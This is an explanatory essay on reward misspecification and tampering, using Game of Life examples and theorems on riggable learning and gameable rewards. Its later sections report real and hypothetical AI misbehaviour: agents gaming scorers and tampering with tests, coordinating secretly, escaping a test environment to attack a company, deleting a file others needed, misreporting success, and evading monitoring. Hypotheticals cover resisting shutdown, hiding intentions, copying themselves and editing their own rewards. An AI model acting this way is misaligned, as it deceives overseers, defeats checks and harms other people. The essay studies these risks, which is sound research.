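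In their example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what the first parent the child asks says. If the parents are certain to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because the chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks. It is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the choice of parent determines the career. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can pick a career by picking which parent to ask.

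Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. An unriggable process may still be influenceable, but if the set of possible worlds is large enough, it has the same expected reward function as some uninfluenceable process. That uninfluenceable process may use strange rewards. In the independent-parents example, one of these rewards is one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward.

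An unriggable process can therefore still produce the wrong behaviour. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess, and the agent's reward is for that side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards. Each reward has a probability of one half whether or not the agent swaps them, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap them, because it is easier to lose a game on purpose than to win one.

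Armstrong and colleagues also tested the career example on a 4 × 3 grid. The agent starts next to some money, worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. The father is one square away and the mother two, and each step costs 0.1. Until the agent has asked a parent, it counts each reward at half its value. Armstrong and colleagues treated the mother's answer as correct and compared the ordinary agent with one whose reward is whatever the mother would say if asked:

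| What the agent knows in advance | What the ordinary agent does | Its own valuation | True value | Value for the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs of answers equally likely | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
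| The parents agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it already knows, because the money doesn't count in full until she answers. Going straight to the money would have been better under both rewards. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice. In the second row, the agent avoids a question because it knows the answer would lower its reward.

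The other agent's reward illustrates a general method for making any learning process uninfluenceable. If someone tells an agent to maximise the reward that will be written in an envelope an hour from now, the agent can write the reward itself. If the instruction instead refers to what would have been in the envelope had nobody switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by writing in it. Working out what people would have written is difficult, because software can't rerun the designer without the agent as it can a Life board.

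The method also conflicts with the reason for learning online. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so a designer who wants an uninfluenceable one must decide a great deal in advance. If Raemon is right that part of what is valuable is working out what is valuable, fixing the learning process in advance has the same drawback as fixing the reward.

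### An agent made of cells

In all of these models, the agent still chooses its actions from outside the world. An agent inside Life would itself be a pattern of cells, subject to the same rule as the reward device. *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research* lists, among earlier uses of Life, a 2021 post in which Alex Flint asked how much such a pattern could control. In his example, the board is 10³⁰ cells on each side. Someone may arrange a corner region 10²⁰ cells on each side, one part in 10²⁰ of the area, and the rest is random. Flint asked whether the corner could contain a pattern that makes the whole board resemble a giant smiley face after 10⁶⁰ generations.

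No corner pattern can work for every possible filling. If the rest of the board is empty except for a copy of the pattern in the opposite corner, rotated 180 degrees, the board will keep that symmetry forever, so it can never show a smiley face, which lacks it. Flint therefore asked only for success on nearly all random fillings. He suggested that any pattern able to do this would have to perceive, reason and act much as an AI system does. Some readers disagreed, arguing that a random region settles into fairly predictable debris, so a fixed clearing procedure might be enough.

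A pattern that could reshape the whole board could also reach and rebuild a reward device anywhere on it. But if no pattern can control what lies around it, the designer can't build a reward device that keeps its surroundings clear.

Krakovna and Kumar's definitions of optimisation in Life help describe what such a device would need. A pattern is *robust* for a property, within a set of surroundings, if the board eventually has that property when the pattern starts in any of those surroundings. An eater, for example, is robust against a glider arriving on the right path, because the board ends up containing only the eater. A pattern is *retargetable* if small changes to it produce patterns that are robust for different properties. For example, turning a glider gun changes where its gliders go, and changing the tape of a computer made of cells changes what it computes.

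A designer would want a reward device to keep working whatever the agent does, but would also want to be able to correct it. These two properties may conflict, because something in the surroundings could make the same small change that the designer would use to correct the device. For example, if the designer can correct it by flipping a few cells, a few well-aimed gliders may be able to corrupt it.

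### Debris, gliders and walls

It is hard to build anything that lasts in Conway's Game of Life. A block recovers if it loses any one of its four cells, because the missing cell has three live neighbours and comes back. But if someone switches on one extra cell that shares an edge with the block, the board is empty four generations later. When people discussed Krakovna and Kumar's definitions, nobody knew whether any pattern could recover from a change to an arbitrary single cell.

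A random board soon settles into "ash", a scatter of small still lifes and oscillators. Ash is easy to clear if it consists only of well-separated blocks. Callahan, in an exchange with Howell (1994), described a method that clears the blocks one diagonal at a time. If no diagonal touches more than k blocks, k groups of three gliders clear the lowest diagonal, and the process then repeats on the next one up.

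Ordinary ash is much harder. Contributors to *Life inside the game of life*, a forum thread that itaibn started, tried firing gliders into it. Evenly spaced gliders sent at long intervals could cut a narrow path, which reached 10,000 cells in some runs. At one glider every 200 generations, extending the path by one cell took about 20 gliders. A method for cutting slightly wider paths seemed to work at first, but failed in further tests reported in January 2015. Some debris also absorbs any regular stream of gliders and permanently blocks the path.

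The contributors wanted to build patterns that copy themselves, and one pointed out that such a pattern would spread even if it failed almost half the time. Dave Greene, another Life enthusiast, later commented on Flint's post that experiments up to October 2021 had made a workable clearing mechanism look much more likely. Nobody had fully demonstrated one, and he did not expect it to be foolproof. An imperfect mechanism might be good enough for drawing a smiley face, but a reward device that failed almost half the time would be of little use.

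A reward device would also have to withstand an agent that chooses where to aim its gliders. One old proposal for protecting a pattern is to surround it with widely spaced blocks. A single glider that hits a block never produces another glider, but it usually moves or destroys the block, so an agent with a glider gun could wear the shield away. A guard post beside a glider's path could not warn the device before the glider arrived, because no pattern can cross empty space faster than a glider. The limit is one cell every two generations, counting a diagonal step as two cells. Sensors can also be fooled. One plan in the forum thread was to test whether a spot was clear by setting off a small reaction there and waiting for a glider to return, but the right arrangement of debris could send back a glider even though the spot wasn't clear.

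An agent can also destroy the evidence of what it did. After it erases a block by adding one cell, the empty board is identical to one that never held a block, so no later inspection could reveal the change. *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research* recommends rules under which no two boards lead to the same next board. An inspector who could see every cell of such a world could run it backwards and find any tampering. But nobody could permanently clear debris from a finite board of this kind, because the board must eventually return to its starting state, including the debris.

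## Do results from toy worlds carry over to real AI systems?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test did something close to reward tampering in a toy world. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with one another, posted over 70,000 messages to an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Agents also escaped from the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anyone who had worked through reward tampering on a grid could have predicted this general kind of behaviour, though not the details. But one match doesn't make grids a reliable guide, and researchers disagree about how much we can learn from them.

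### Why the failures should persist

On the nine-cell board, the designer knows every rule and the agent sees every cell, yet a reward for live cells leads the agent to destroy the only moving pattern. Outside toy worlds, people write rewards without knowing all the rules and rely on sensors that report only part of what happens, which doesn't make the task easier. The particular exploits won't carry over, but their cause should, because the reward still leaves out something the designer wanted.

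A loophole can be harder to find in a large world than in a toy one, so weak agents may never come across it and should game their rewards less. This objection to generalizing from toy worlds applies less as agents improve.

Reward functions that specialists design for realistic tasks have the same kinds of fault. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* applied eight simple sanity checks to reward functions from research published in leading venues and found flaws in nearly all of them. According to *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, experts typically search by hand for a substitute that gives rewards more often, because the true measure of success often gives them too rarely for an agent to learn from. The designers of the bicycle reward did much the same.

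The theorems seem to carry over even more directly, because Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues holds in every finite world where the agent can reach every state. A language model that writes up to 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 works in a finite world. If a state is the text so far, there are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ states.

The theorem also requires a policy set in which every action probability can vary independently. A network with a trillion adjustable numbers can't vary them all independently across 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ states, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the policies that one network can represent. Its conclusion still nearly always holds, because the calculus that Bhamidipaty and colleagues used for action probabilities also works for the network's own numbers. For two rewards to be ungameable, the same adjustment to those numbers would have to raise both returns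 fastest at every setting where neither return is flat.

Skalse, the first author of the impossibility theorem, makes a broader case for theory in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* (2025). He wants numerical safety guarantees that rest on assumptions other people can check, and he doesn't think experiments alone can provide them for very powerful systems. He sets out to determine how similar two goals must be before an agent can safely pursue one in place of the other, and which reward-learning methods are guaranteed to get that close.

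Comparing two reward functions entry by entry can give a misleading measure of their similarity. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 changes every nonzero entry but leaves the order of policies the same. If every entry is within a thousandth of a point of zero, negating the reward barely changes the entries but reverses the order of policies.

Skalse also argues that language models have not made this work obsolete. Developers can train a model to imitate people, but its performance then stays tied to theirs. A chess program needs something like a reward to invent strategies no human has played. He adds that the theory is about the problem of choosing actions over time, whatever algorithm is used, much as game theory applies to conflicts in which nobody calculates an equilibrium. He thinks that with more researchers, a mathematical theory of how to specify goals could take one to three years. It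 would not cover "inner alignment", the question of whether a trained system adopts the goal it was given, and he accepts that this may be the bigger problem.

### What the grids leave out

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, explains the gap in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). The kind of agent he discusses plans using a learned estimate of how good each plan is, and the reward function only corrects that estimate afterwards. His example is a person who refuses an addictive drug. Taking the drug would produce a high reward in the brain, but the person rejects it in advance because of their learned values.

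A flawed reward may do less harm than its best policy would suggest, because the trained agent may not learn to pursue what the reward favours. For the same reason, a perfect reward may not be enough to prevent harm. If the agent's learned estimate of the reward favours copying itself elsewhere or editing its reward function, correcting the estimate afterwards is too late to prevent the action. Small grids largely hide this problem because an agent can try every action in every state until its estimates match the reward, whereas nobody can train an agent on every situation it will meet in the real world.

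A grid agent that learns a table of values also has no concept of cheating, so telling it not to cheat would have no effect. Language models, by contrast, are trained on a great deal of text about cheating. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more under some of the instructions, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure.

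The same ability to generalise can spread bad behaviour. Faisal describes research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misconduct. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents a new problem with no record of other agents' work. Of those that had earlier seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A table of values for one grid can't carry cheating over to another task, so toy worlds may understate how far gaming can spread.

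### An odd model of physics

The Game of Life also differs from the real world in having no obvious counterpart to the conservation of energy or momentum, as *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research* points out. Objects often vanish, and most collisions destroy both objects. Its rule is not reversible, whereas the laws of physics appear to be, to a very good approximation.

One alternative it lists is the Single Rotation Rule. This rule divides the board into 2 × 2 squares and turns any square with exactly one live cell by 90 degrees. It then shifts the division one cell diagonally and repeats. Turning the squares back undoes each step, and the number of live cells never changes. Under any reversible rule, if two moving patterns collide, something must eventually leave the area. Otherwise the area would behave like a small closed board, which has to return to its starting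 state.

Such a rule would make objects sturdier, but agents could still game the simple rewards. Suppose an agent may switch on one cell per step and earns a point for each live cell. The Single Rotation Rule preserves the number of live cells, so the agent can keep adding them until the board is full. A full board never changes, because the rule only alters 2×2 squares with exactly one live cell. This exploit is easier than in Life, where the highest known lasting density of live cells is one half.

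A reward for change is no better. If a board with joined edges and an even width and height has one live cell in the same corner of every square, every square turns at every step. Half of all cells change each time, the maximum under this rule, and the board repeats every four steps. This pattern is the counterpart of Venetian blinds. Theorem 1 also applies here if the agent can reach every state.

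Reversibility matters more for an agent that is itself made of cells. In the discussion of the post, its author argued that long-term optimisation is impossible on a finite reversible board, because the board visits all the states it can reach equally often. Another participant replied that the starting state still determines which states the board can reach. Both points seem right. A designer could choose a good cycle for such a board, but no pattern inside it could keep the board in its best state forever.

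### The dispute over rewards for future agents

The practical importance of these results depends partly on whether developers will again rely on agents that learn mainly from reward. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading figures in reinforcement learning, predict that they will. They propose basing rewards on real-world measurements, such as profit, exam results or energy consumption. A neural network would combine these to suit each request. For "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The network would then adjust the combination based on how satisfied users said they were.

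Byrnes replies that an agent could game every one of these signals. It could raise the step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise and preventing anyone from switching the agent off. If the reward includes the user's satisfaction, the agent could force the user to report being satisfied. Silver had suggested in a podcast that an agent told to make paperclips would change course once it noticed people's distress, though he didn't claim to have the answers. Byrnes responds that the agent might change the people so that they showed less distress. He compares a space of 100 adjustable signals to a "100-dimensional snake pit", in which a clever way of choosing doesn't help because every choice is dangerous.

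The Game of Life has a two-dimensional version of the pit. Suppose the designer can adjust how much the reward counts live cells and how much it counts change. A pattern called Venetian blinds scores as high as any known lasting pattern on both, so adjusting the reward in response to complaints would never remove the incentive to build it.

The best defence of Silver and Sutton is that a reward doesn't have to be right for long if people keep correcting it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that a changing reward can work, but only if the agent wastes nothing and never changes the world faster than people can respond. Byrnes thinks capable agents will violate the second condition. Today, programmers train an agent, see what it does, and fix the reward. An agent good enough at planning would treat that fix as an obstacle and hide its intentions until nobody could stop it.

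His claim that every available reward is dangerous goes further than the theorems, which show only that an imperfect reward ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. That error may be harmless. To conclude that the rewards are dangerous, he also assumes that a strong planner will find the worst cases and be able to act on them. He says that rewarding an agent only for results within the next hour would weaken its reasons to seize control, but would give up the long-term planning that makes such agents attractive.

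In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes says that no one knows what the right reward function is. One difficulty is that the software can penalise only the lies it detects, so a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught. In the gridworld with a supervisor, for example, the trained models took the forbidden shortcut when the supervisor was away.

Byrnes looks mainly to the human brain, whose built-in rewards at least sometimes produce compassion and respect for norms. He suspects these rewards depend partly on what a person is thinking, not only on what the person does. The models in earlier sections could represent such a reward only if the state included the agent's internal workings. Byrnes thinks a suitable reward probably exists but is open to the possibility that nobody can build one. He expects that finding the right settings would take some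 trial and error, and cautions that any test environment will differ from the real world. An agent that passes its tests might still turn out to care about other AIs but not about people.

### How often current models cheat

Current systems are mostly language models, which Byrnes regards as a different and easier case. In 2025 he expected AI companies to correct their models' dishonesty soon by ordinary debugging. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, offers a partial check on that prediction. It measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one run, an agent asked to free up space deleted a large file that another team was still using. These are some of the results,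 as Faisal reports them:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0–19.5% |
| Four models with public weights | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The margins of error are large, so small differences in rank mean little. Claude Opus 5.5's true rate, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and bottom of the ranking is far too large to be chance.

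All the models faced the same scenarios and had the same opportunities to cheat, so the nearly eightyfold difference in their rates comes from the models and how their developers trained them, which Theorem 1 doesn't address. The theorem concerns whether an exploit exists and not how often an agent will use it, so a rate of 0.8% doesn't count against it and a rate of 62.8% doesn't confirm it. A single cheating run is enough to show that an exploit exists, and even a rate of zero would not show that none did. Developers also didn't train these models on the tracker's scoring rules, so the rates don't measure how good the training rewards were.

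Greater ability doesn't necessarily lead to more gaming. Pan and colleagues found that larger networks exploited some proxies that smaller ones did not, but GPT-6.2 Astra, which is among the most capable models available, cheated least. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran cybersecurity tests in which five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. AISI concluded that cheating depends largely on training techniques and not just on ability, according to a Chinese news report on the tests (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*).

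How often a model cheats also depends on its setting. In Vaid's experiments, agents that rarely cheated when alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Rates in ordinary use may differ from those in tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misreporting of success in about 2% of them and severe evasion of monitoring in about 2%. It doesn't report how much the two groups overlapped.

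These figures count only detected cheating. AISI calls its rates lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs under ordinary instructions, on a type of test where an earlier government audit had found it in 0.3% of logs. The top of Gray Swan's table fits Byrnes's prediction, but the bottom shows that not every developer has managed to reduce cheating. Developers can train against cheating only when they notice it, so a low rate may mean that a model has learned either not to cheat or to cheat in ways the tests don't catch.
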